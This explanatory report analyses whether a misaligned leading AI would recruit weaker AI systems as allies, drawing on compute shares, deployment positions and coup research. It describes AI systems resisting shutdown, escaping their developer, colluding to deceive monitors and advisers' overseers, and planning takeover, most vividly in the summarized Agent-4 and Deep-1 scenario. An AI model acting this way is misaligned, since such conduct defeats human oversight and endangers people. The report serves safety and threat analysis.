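# Why a capability-leading AI might still need weaker AI allies

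## What does it mean for an AI to lead, and what would count as an ally?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The mismatch can be small, as when a coding assistant edits a test so that its faulty program appears to pass. AI safety researchers worry most about larger mismatches, in which a capable system tries to gain power over people because power would help it reach some other goal. Much of the classic literature describes a single system doing this against everyone else. But the most capable AI system in the world could still control only a small part of it, while other AI systems, including less capable ones, hold what it lacks. This raises the question of whether it would seek their help.

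An AI with an unwelcome goal will not necessarily seek power. In an essay on when power-seeking becomes a real worry, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three groups of conditions. The system must act on plans it has made itself and understand the world well enough to notice plans that humans would forbid. It must care about results far enough in the future that it would have time to use any power it gained. And it must judge its best forbidden plan better, all things considered, than its best permitted one. Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that come close to meeting the first two groups of conditions, because a good artificial employee needs much the same qualities. He thinks it is much less clear that systems will meet the third, which depends on what they could achieve if they tried.

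### Capability and power

Capability is what one copy of a system can do, such as the hardest problem it can solve or the longest task it can finish without help. Power is what a system can bring about in the world, and much of it depends on things outside the model. A system needs compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. It also needs access to accounts, files and machines, which its permissions determine. Legal control matters because somebody owns the hardware, signs the contracts and may switch the system off. Trust matters too, because people act on the advice of some systems and ignore the advice of others.

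Suppose the most capable model in the world runs only inside its developer's data centre, where it does research tasks and monitoring software checks its work, while a much weaker model approves payments for thousands of firms. The research model could reason better than the payments model on any subject, but it cannot move the firms' money.

An AI can turn capability into power. It may earn money, find flaws in software or persuade people, and it can use the compute it gains to train a more capable successor. But this takes time, and much of the disagreement about allies is about how long it takes.

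In this report, *the leader* is the misaligned AI system that is more capable than any other at the time. A *capability lead* is an advantage in what a single copy can do, regardless of how many copies are running or what they control.

### How large a lead is in late 2026

Public test scores give some idea of how far apart the best systems are. They measure only capability, so they are not evidence that the models are misaligned.

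The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174. The previous high was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress. That lead lasted only about a week, because by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The top models were also close in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first and Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind at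 166.

A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind the older Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Testers also disagree about the November models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it on a robotics test, 79 to 75. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. A leading AI might therefore be second-best at something its plan requires.

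Potential allies could also be further behind the leader. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, give one measure of how far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens between releases. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

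The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, was about equal to the closed models of half a year earlier. A model that far behind can still be capable. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test at Epoch, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human input and for about $1,000 each.

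All these comparisons cover released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The most capable system at any moment may well be private, so the true lead could be wider than the public one, but we can't tell from public scores by how much.

### A conditional question

The argument about allies concerns what a misaligned leading AI would have reason to do if one existed. No one has shown that any leading AI system has a plan to take power, alone or with others.

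Some of the most direct evidence on whether one does exist comes from Anthropic and its outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right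 to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none.

Tests on ordinary work also show limits. When Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's own work, none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A system that speeds up work on its own successors could turn a lead of weeks into a much longer one.

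### Who counts as an ally

In this argument, an ally is an AI system that knows about the leader's plan and bargains with the leader. Other AI systems can serve the plan, or fail to stop it, without doing either.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | Another AI system with its own goals that knowingly helps the leader, or knowingly keeps silent, in return for something | An AI that checks the leader's work discovers the plan and reports nothing, because the leader has promised it a share of the gains |
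| Copy | Another running instance of the leader's own trained model | A second instance in a different data centre carries on the leader's task because it has the same goals |
| Unwitting helper | A system or person that serves the plan without knowing of it | A purchasing agent orders chips after a request that looks routine |
| Compromised system | A system that the leader controls directly, whatever that system's own goals | The leader takes over a firm's scheduling software and runs it |
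| Bystander | A system that neither serves the plan nor has any bargain with the leader | A translation model in the same data centre goes on translating |

The terms in the table are not cleanly separated. Carlsmith counts every running copy as a separate AI, since humans may monitor the messages between copies and so make it hard for them to coordinate. This report gives copies their own term because they are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, and so may cooperate without being offered anything in return. But each copy might want power for itself in particular, much as clones of a ruthless egoist would be rivals. The leading AI would then have to win over such a copy as it would an unrelated system.

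AIs can also strike a bargain without communicating, since, as Carlsmith points out, they could coordinate by correctly anticipating one another's behaviour. An AI that checks the leader's work and doesn't report a problem it finds, because it expects a reward later, is an ally. If it reports nothing because it missed the problem, it is a bystander. A human reading the empty report cannot tell which of these happened.

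### Would a leader need anyone?

One long-standing expectation is that an AI system far enough ahead would not need partners. In a 2014 book that Carlsmith quotes, Nick Bostrom describes a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other superiority great enough to bring a system "complete world domination". A system with this advantage could take control of the world without anyone's help, even if everyone else opposed it.

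Carlsmith explains that such a position makes the choice to seize power much simpler. The system can ignore the consequences of failure, because its attempt is almost certain to succeed. If it is reluctant to lie, for example, it has so many other options that it can probably find one that doesn't require lying. Even a mild preference for being in control could then be enough to motivate the attempt. Allies would add almost nothing to its chances of success, and they would want a share of the power.

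How might one system get so far ahead? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model, in which the first power-seeking AI tries to disable all potential rivals before the next one can protect itself. Let AT be the time the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT the time the second system needs to put up a defence, and LT the lag between their starts. The first system ends up alone if

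AT < LT + DT

The lag gives the attacker a head start, so a defender that prepares exactly as fast as the attacker still loses. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, the first system is almost certain to end up alone. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, the probability that it ends up alone falls to about 0.3%.

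The late-2026 gaps concern models that nobody thinks capable of such an attack, so they can only illustrate the formula. A three-month lead would be ample if disabling every rival took days, but far too short if it took years of building factories and winning people's trust. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking an attack would be quick. They argue that in cybersecurity the attacker has the edge when both sides spend little, because it needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, though heavier spending may shift the balance towards defence. In the simple form of their model, however, the second system can only defend itself and cannot bargain with the first system or anyone else.

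The opposing view expects a period in which no single system could win alone but several together might. Carlsmith takes both possibilities seriously. If AI capabilities escalate very fast, he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans across the board, would have a decisive strategic advantage. His best guess is that even a barely superintelligent system could break through present-day efforts to contain it. But by the time such a system arrived, somewhat weaker AIs would already be at work in large numbers, some improving computer security and some watching the new system on its developer's behalf, and rival projects would be advancing quickly. He also thinks it is unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over a great many fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

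Carlsmith uses the term *global vulnerability condition* for the wider danger, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, because active efforts to restrict them succeed, or through some mix of the two. The extreme case is a single system with a decisive strategic advantage. In milder cases the threat comes from several systems, which may work together or break away separately. For example, if company A's best model turns against its developers and people ask company B's best model to help stop it, humanity might lose control because B's model joins A's or goes its own way at the same time. Carlsmith thinks the world may well avoid a single all-powerful system, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems holding it back. He expects the milder forms of vulnerability to be much harder to avoid because those same systems could team up with it.

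Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about a world with many AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI wins, humanity has only that chance of a winner that shares its values. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would side with people, and humanity might keep some influence by joining alliances, as small states do. This reasoning requires the systems' values to vary independently. Carlsmith doubts that they would, because similar training methods at different companies may produce similar faults, and having many systems offers no protection if they all share the same fault.

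Unlike the older story, which needs only one misaligned system, the coalition story needs several that can coordinate. Coordination must also serve their interests, even though a deal between AIs with different values often leaves less for each. Carlsmith adds that the story also needs an explanation of why the AIs would choose this deal over one with a group of humans who keep a meaningful share of control. An ally reduces what the leader gains from success, so it has to make success considerably more likely. Whether a weaker system can do that depends on what it controls.

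## What compute and deployments could weaker AIs bring?

The simplest reason a leading AI might want weaker allies is to use the chips they run on. A trained model is a file of numbers that needs chips to run, and each running copy takes up some of the chips' time. A company with a stronger model but few chips can therefore run only a few copies, while a company with a weaker model and many chips may get more done overall.

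### Quality times copies

Suppose the work an AI system can do depends on how good each copy is and how many copies are running:

total work = quality of one copy × number of copies

The number of copies of an AI that can run at once is the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs. Better training raises quality, but only more chips, or a model that needs less compute to run, can raise the number of copies.

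An AI can be easily the most capable in the world and still do less work than weaker AIs combined if they have more compute. Suppose the leader runs on 20% of the world's compute and weaker AIs run on the other 80%. Suppose also that every copy needs the same amount of compute, and that one copy of the leader does the work of three weaker copies. The leader then does 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units of work and the others do 0.8, so its share of all AI work is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. If one of the weaker AIs, with 20% of the world's compute, joins the leader, the pair does 0.8 units and the rest do 0.6, so the pair's share is about 57%.

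To pass half without an ally, the leader would have to be better still. If *s* is its share of compute and *q* is the number of weaker copies that one of its own copies can match, it needs

q > (1 − s) / s

If the leader has 20% of compute, q must be above 4, and if it has 10%, q must be above 9. The ally in the example is larger than necessary. Any ally with more than 10% of compute would take the pair past half, because its work is added to the leader's side and subtracted from the other side.

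The leader would gain more if the ally handed over its chips instead of running on them itself. Copies of the leader running on all 40% would do two thirds of the world's AI work. But the ally would then have given up what made it worth bargaining with.

This arithmetic treats three weaker copies as a full substitute for one copy of the leader. That may be about right for answering customers' emails, but it is wrong for a task like finding a difficult proof, where a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never manage what one exceptional mathematician does in a month. If taking power depended on a task that no number of weaker copies could do, allies could not help with it, and the other 80% of compute would not protect anyone. For other tasks, such as building a factory, extra copies of any quality soon stop helping because the work has to wait for machines and people.

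The example also assumes that every AI outside the pair works against it, but many would take no side. If half of the other 80% of compute were used to recommend videos and translate documents, the leader's 0.6 units would face only 0.4, and it would be ahead without an ally. An ally is therefore most useful to the leader when the remaining AIs would resist. Even doing more than half of all AI work would not amount to winning, since people would still own the hardware and command the armies.

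### How many copies?

Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety research, estimated how many copies of an AI its developer could run in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do roughly any intellectual job a person can do from a computer. Drawing on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. As much compute as the training took could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips.

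Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumed that the AIs would coordinate with one another. Without that assumption, large numbers of AIs could also oppose a leading AI, because a rival developer that used a similar amount of compute on a slightly worse model could run hundreds of millions of copies too.

An AI's share of compute is only a rough guide to its share of running copies, because chips with the same raw computing power can differ greatly in how well they run a model. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An ally with newer chips might therefore bring more copies than its share of raw compute suggests.

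### Who has the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The first figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover compute used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last two columns use the formula above and an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

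| Developer | Compute in use, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of world total | How many times better its AI must be to outwork all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 25 |

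Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but the number operating could be as low as 12 million if installation takes six months. OpenAI's share would then be nearer 15%.

No developer had the 20% that the example gives the leader. With shares like these, a single ally would not be enough to reach half of all AI work. A leader three times as good as its rivals, running on 11% of compute, would do about 27% of the work, and an ally the size of Google DeepMind would raise that to 35%. Even a coalition with the AIs of all four other developers would do just under half. The remaining compute is spread across smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems for biology, robotics and choosing which posts people see.

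These shares could change within a few years. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI, the two largest users start with 20% of compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their joint share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If they split that evenly, a leading AI at one of them would need to be only one and a half times as good as the others to outwork them combined. It would need allies less, and only the other large developer's AI could help it much.

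Countries differ even more than companies in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. 何 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of export controls. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

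In the earlier example, all the compute in China would bring the leader and its ally level with everyone else, with 0.7 units on each side. That is a lot for one partner to contribute, but it would take every AI chip in the country. A leader might also have other reasons to want a partner there.

### The story of Agent-4 and Deep-1

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is the fullest published account of such a partnership. It is a fictional variant of the forecasting group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The main changes are that several American companies are almost level and that the most capable AI resists when humans try to shut it down. A story can't show that real systems would behave this way, but this one specifies what each partner has, wants and gets at every stage.

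The American company OpenBrain begins a month ahead of two domestic rivals and more than six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. DeepCent steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2, adapts it and calls the result Deep-1. By September 2027 OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which outperforms human experts at AI research, hacking and much else. Agent-4 has settled on long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals. Some of the developers are growing suspicious, and Agent-4 expects that they may shut it down or retrain it.

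Agent-4 could try to copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres. It keeps that as a last resort because an escaped copy would have little compute, no alibi if caught, and no powerful partner. It prefers to let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed. The stolen copy would arrive at DeepCent, which has plenty of chips, and the theft would look like the earlier ones. The copy would also have a potential partner there in Deep-1, which already handles DeepCent's security, writes its training code and decides which experiments to run.

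Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it trusts neither Agent-4 nor the people at DeepCent. It runs a few copies of Agent-4, learns of its situation and chooses to cooperate. To prevent betrayal, the two systems form something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work as one entity throughout DeepCent's research. Agent-4 contributes ideas for better algorithms, which make Deep-1 far more capable.

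In October a leaked memo makes Agent-4's misalignment a public issue. The US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the President judges that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In China, Deep-1 encourages experts to doubt the American findings. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway. It can do without them because Deep-1, which it now renames Deep-2, is nearly as good.

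Some copies of Agent-4 have already escaped. Agent-4 releases its weights to the public and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen of these governments reject an American offer of compute that comes with inspections, and begin using Agent-4. Some later put it in charge of drone and missile targeting, while Deep-2 gains control of a large part of China's military technology.

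By late November, Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against one another. Waiting would make their position worse, because the US government has moved most of OpenBrain's compute to Elara-3's developer and Elara-3 will soon be far ahead. The two AIs hope that an Iranian drone strike on an American company's data centre will start a wider war. When the US responds with restraint, they propose a settlement to Elara-3. Elara-3, whose goals match what its developers intended, reports the talks to the White House, which accepts the settlement. Deep-2 will receive 50% of space beyond Earth, Agent-4 will receive 25%, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

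Agent-4, which began as the leader, gets half as much as the partner it recruited. In the scenario, this is because Deep-2 has more compute and the trust of the Chinese leadership, who are much more powerful than any government hosting Agent-4. The model of quality times copies gives a similar answer, because once two systems are about equally capable, the one with more compute contributes more. In the example where each system has 20% of compute, the leader does three quarters of the pair's work and might claim three quarters of the gains. Agent-4, however, teaches Deep-1 much of what makes it better in exchange for the alliance, and then loses most of its chips.

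Each partner would betray the other as soon as it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so both do better by cooperating. In the scenario, this mutual dependence would probably not sustain the later deal with Elara-3, because Elara-3 might become strong enough to defeat the other two. The three AIs therefore design a fourth, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips and enforce the deal. Governments switch off about 90% of AI compute until enough new chips exist for Consensus-1.

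Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the story's events, finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have followed. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. The story's main author thinks the final deal could plausibly collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The alliance also depends on Agent-4 being right about Deep-1, since it would not have formed if Deep-1 had reported the approach to DeepCent.

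### Influence without control

The main objection to these calculations is that a deployed AI does not own its compute. Its developer can switch it off, and often the developer does not own the chips either. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mainly from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At least two companies, the developer and the owner of the chips, can therefore cut off the compute of an AI at OpenAI or Anthropic.

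Companies can also transfer compute without any AI having a say. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had been using a few months earlier. If an AI at xAI had promised those chips to a leading AI, this ordinary rental contract would have left it unable to deliver them.

A deployed AI may have *influence* over compute, meaning that its job lets it affect what the chips do. It has *control* only if it can keep using the chips when their owner wants it to stop. Deep-1 has a great deal of influence at DeepCent because it picks the experiments and writes the training code. The merged entity runs through all of DeepCent's research, but this doesn't amount to control, since DeepCent can still freeze Agent-4.

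An AI's influence depends on what it is deployed to do as well as on how many chips it runs on. A model that answers customers' questions may fill a data centre without controlling what the chips are used for next, while a research model on a tenth as many chips might decide what to train. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between serving customers and research, so an ally could easily control only part of the compute it runs on.

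In the example, the leader and its ally do 0.8 of the world's 1.4 units of AI work, or 57%. If each could secretly divert a tenth of its compute and had to spend the rest on its ordinary duties, the pair would direct 0.08 units, or about 6% of the total. To direct half of the total, they would have to divert almost 90% of their compute, and their developers would almost certainly notice that their products had stopped working. The 57% figure therefore applies to an open struggle in which humans can no longer switch the systems off. While the AIs are still acting in secret, 6% is the more relevant figure. That share would not let them overpower anyone, but it might be enough for a plan that required some hidden research.

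A developer that wanted to stop every copy of its model could also need several other companies to act. Cloud companies such as Microsoft run OpenAI's models for their own customers, on chips not usually counted in OpenAI's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that counting them might add about 25% to that total. The developer may be unable to move this compute to other work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

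Karnofsky accepted in his Cold Takes post that humans could greatly reduce the number of hostile AIs by shutting down the few sites that held most of the servers. He concluded that the AIs would first need somewhere to run that humans could not, or would not, switch off. They might try to buy or steal such a place, but an ally at another developer or in another country might already have one.

### When the leader is shut down

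An AI at a second developer in the same country gives the leader some protection against its own company's decisions, but much less against the government's, because the government can order both companies to act. In the AI Futures story, the President uses emergency powers to make OpenBrain sell most of its compute to a competitor. Such an order would be harder to enforce on chips than on companies. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have capacity equal to only about 27% of the AI compute in use. A government that closed only the biggest sites would miss most of the chips.

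A second country has its own government, which may distrust the first. If each government has a 50% chance of shutting the leader down and they decide independently, the chance that both do so is 25%. But they would probably look at much of the same evidence, which would make the chance higher. In the story, China freezes Agent-4 soon after the American shutdown, so running in a second country gains the leader only a few weeks.

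Deep-2 keeps running through all of this. People who want to stop Agent-4 have no reason to stop a different model whose developer regards it as its own. An ally can therefore survive a shutdown that stops every known copy of the leader. But the ally has its own goals, so the leader's share depends on the ally keeping their bargain.

The leader might also look for a country that would lose too much by shutting it down. In the AI Futures Project's account, Agent-4 reasons that the United States and China can give it up because each has another strong model, while other countries would be left with nothing comparable. However, less than a fifth of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to places outside the United States and China. If a leader three times as good as its rivals ran on all of that compute, it would do about 40% of the world's AI work. An ally with every chip in China would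 raise their combined share to 47%.

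## Why would other AIs' positions among humans matter?

An AI system's *position* is what it can do because of the job people have given it, beyond what its skill alone would allow. A job can come with access to a company's bank account and its managers' trust, and people have given many jobs to AI systems other than the leader. More chips would let the leader run more copies of itself, but wouldn't give those copies that access or trust.

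### What a position adds to skill

The payments model from the earlier example has standing permissions, so it can send money for thousands of firms without needing further access. It has a relationship with each firm's finance manager, who checked its work closely for the first few months and now only skims it. It has a role in purchasing decisions, because each firm's rules require its approval for every large order. Its approvals have physical effects, since a supplier ships machines when the payment arrives.

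Greater capability doesn't by itself give an AI the permissions, trust or formal role that another AI already has. A better model might handle a firm's payments well from the first day, but the finance manager has never seen its work and the firm's rules don't mention it. Some parts of a position also take much longer to acquire than others. An administrator can grant a permission in a minute, while trust may take months of good work, and a new role in military purchasing could require a change in the regulations. A leading AI in a hurry would have the most reason to seek an ally for the parts that take longest, unless it could break into the other system or persuade the humans itself.

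The value of an ally's position also depends on who else could fill the same role. If any of ten models can approve an order, the leader needs only the one that is easiest to win over, so none of them has much bargaining power. If all ten must approve the order, any one of them can block it.

### Who holds positions in 2026

Several developers' models hold such positions. In the table below, the user counts come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, and the business figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which covers American firms that manage their spending through the company Ramp. The last column is about GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, and comes from Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

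| Developer | Users of its consumer assistant | Share of firms on Ramp that paid it in October 2026 | On GenAI.mil at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 40.6% | Yes |
| Google | Gemini: 900 million a month (May 2026) | No figure | Yes |
| Meta | Meta AI: 1 billion a month (May 2025) | No figure | No |
| Anthropic | Claude: about 245 million a month (May 2026, outside estimate) | 44.8% | No |
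| SpaceXAI | Grok: 117 million a month (March 2026) | 6.3% | Yes |

The user counts are only roughly comparable. OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT each week, while most of the others count monthly users. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May, well below Google's own figure. Gemini and Meta AI are also built into products people already had, such as Android phones and WhatsApp, so a large count doesn't show that users rely on these AIs' advice.

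Many businesses use more than one developer's models. Kharazian found that 56.8% of firms on Ramp paid for AI in October. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% paid both, which is about half of the firms that paid for AI. But about 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and most of these are technology, finance and technical services firms. The median firm spends only $16.32 per employee per month.

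These models mostly work on software. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. An AI that writes a company's code may be able to affect everything the code runs. A customer support AI has a relationship with many people but can usually do little for them beyond giving refunds.

Even within one developer's range, the most capable model does only part of the work. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models such as Opus and Fable handled 45% of the text that businesses processed with AI, down from a peak of 53% in August. Some companies had set defaults that steer employees towards cheaper models. Kharazian expects customer service to favour cheap, fast models too. Weaker models could therefore hold many routine positions because a leading AI costs too much.

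Open-weight models hold far fewer of these positions than closed models do. According to Ramp, at most 6.4% of the firms that paid for AI in August used open-weight models. An ally with a useful position in an American business would therefore most likely be a closed model from one of the large developers.

The US military has also chosen several suppliers. Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon intends the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and almost 1.7 million people had used it by July, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). An official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier.

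Most known uses of GenAI.mil involve documents. The military's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. A model used for such work can still play a part in decisions. Officials have used the platform to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026), and Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department. Contract records described in Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI also have ties to the military beyond this platform.

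### When AI replaces the people a coup needs

AIs may later hold much more important positions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why these positions would matter. The report comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and focuses on human plotters, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company.

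Their argument begins with the fact that even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to use force, civil servants carry out orders, and workers keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and on this account, reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

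The check often fails. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A plotter doesn't need everyone's help, and some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Plotters also try to make success look inevitable so that potential opponents give up.

AI could remove the check by doing these people's jobs. If robots and drones replaced soldiers and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need to persuade soldiers. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. The ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup. The paper stresses that all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, deployed widely in governments and armies.

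A misaligned AI leader would face a similar problem, although Forethought does not develop this case. While people still do these jobs, the leader needs people to cooperate or stand aside. Once AI systems do the jobs, the leader needs those systems to do so instead. If every replacement is a copy of the leader with the same goals, the leader already has the cooperation it needs. But if one developer's model runs the army's supplies, another handles its communications and a third flies its drones, the leader may control only one of the three.

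The other two could then be worth more to it than a large amount of compute. The model that flies the drones might not need to attack anyone. If a coup can succeed while most of the army stays in its barracks, an AI that keeps its drones on the ground in return for a share of the gains is a valuable ally.

That same AI could also stop the leader by doing its job properly. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, which would let these systems take over some of the soldiers' old role in preventing them. It also recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects. A misaligned leader would then have to win over more systems before it could act. Using more suppliers would not help much if they all built their products on one project's AI, because that project could still subvert them all.

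A capability lead might also win the leading AI these positions directly. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an army has several suppliers of AI advice, but most personnel use the same system because it is better than the rest. Plotters hack into it and have it tell everyone that their coup has wide support and is already complete. If an army lets its staff choose the best adviser, it could end up depending on one system, and the leading AI would then have less need of allies. Such dependence is less likely because the Pentagon wants to avoid a single supplier and many companies prefer cheaper models.

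### Three advisers who agree

AI systems today most often serve as advisers, and a simple example with illustrative numbers shows what allies could add to an AI's advice. A human has to decide whether to approve a proposal and gives it a 20% chance of being safe. An AI adviser says "safe" for 90% of safe proposals and 30% of unsafe ones.

The odds that the proposal is safe are the chance that it is safe divided by the chance that it is not, so they start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each endorsement is three times as likely for a safe proposal as for an unsafe one (0.9/0.3 = 3), so it triples the odds.

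After one endorsement: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or a 43% chance that the proposal is safe

After three independent endorsements: 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or an 87% chance

Suppose the human approves any proposal with at least an 80% chance of being safe. Two endorsements raise that chance to only 69%, so all three advisers have to endorse the proposal. One adviser's endorsement would be enough only if the human believed that the adviser endorsed fewer than 6% of unsafe proposals, instead of 30%.

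Now suppose the proposal is unsafe, and the leader is one of the three advisers and wants the human to approve it. The leader will say "safe" whatever the truth is, and so will any adviser allied with it. The others give their honest opinions, which are wrong 30% of the time.

| Advisers that always say "safe" | Chance that an unsafe proposal gets all three endorsements |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
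| The leader | 9% |
| The leader and one ally | 30% |
| The leader and two allies | 100% |

Each ally more than triples the leader's chance of getting its way. If all three advisers are working together and always endorse the proposal, their agreement provides no evidence, and the human should still give it a 20% chance of being safe. If all three repeat one honest assessment, the human should give it a 43% chance. But a human who believes the advisers are independent will give it an 87% chance in either case.

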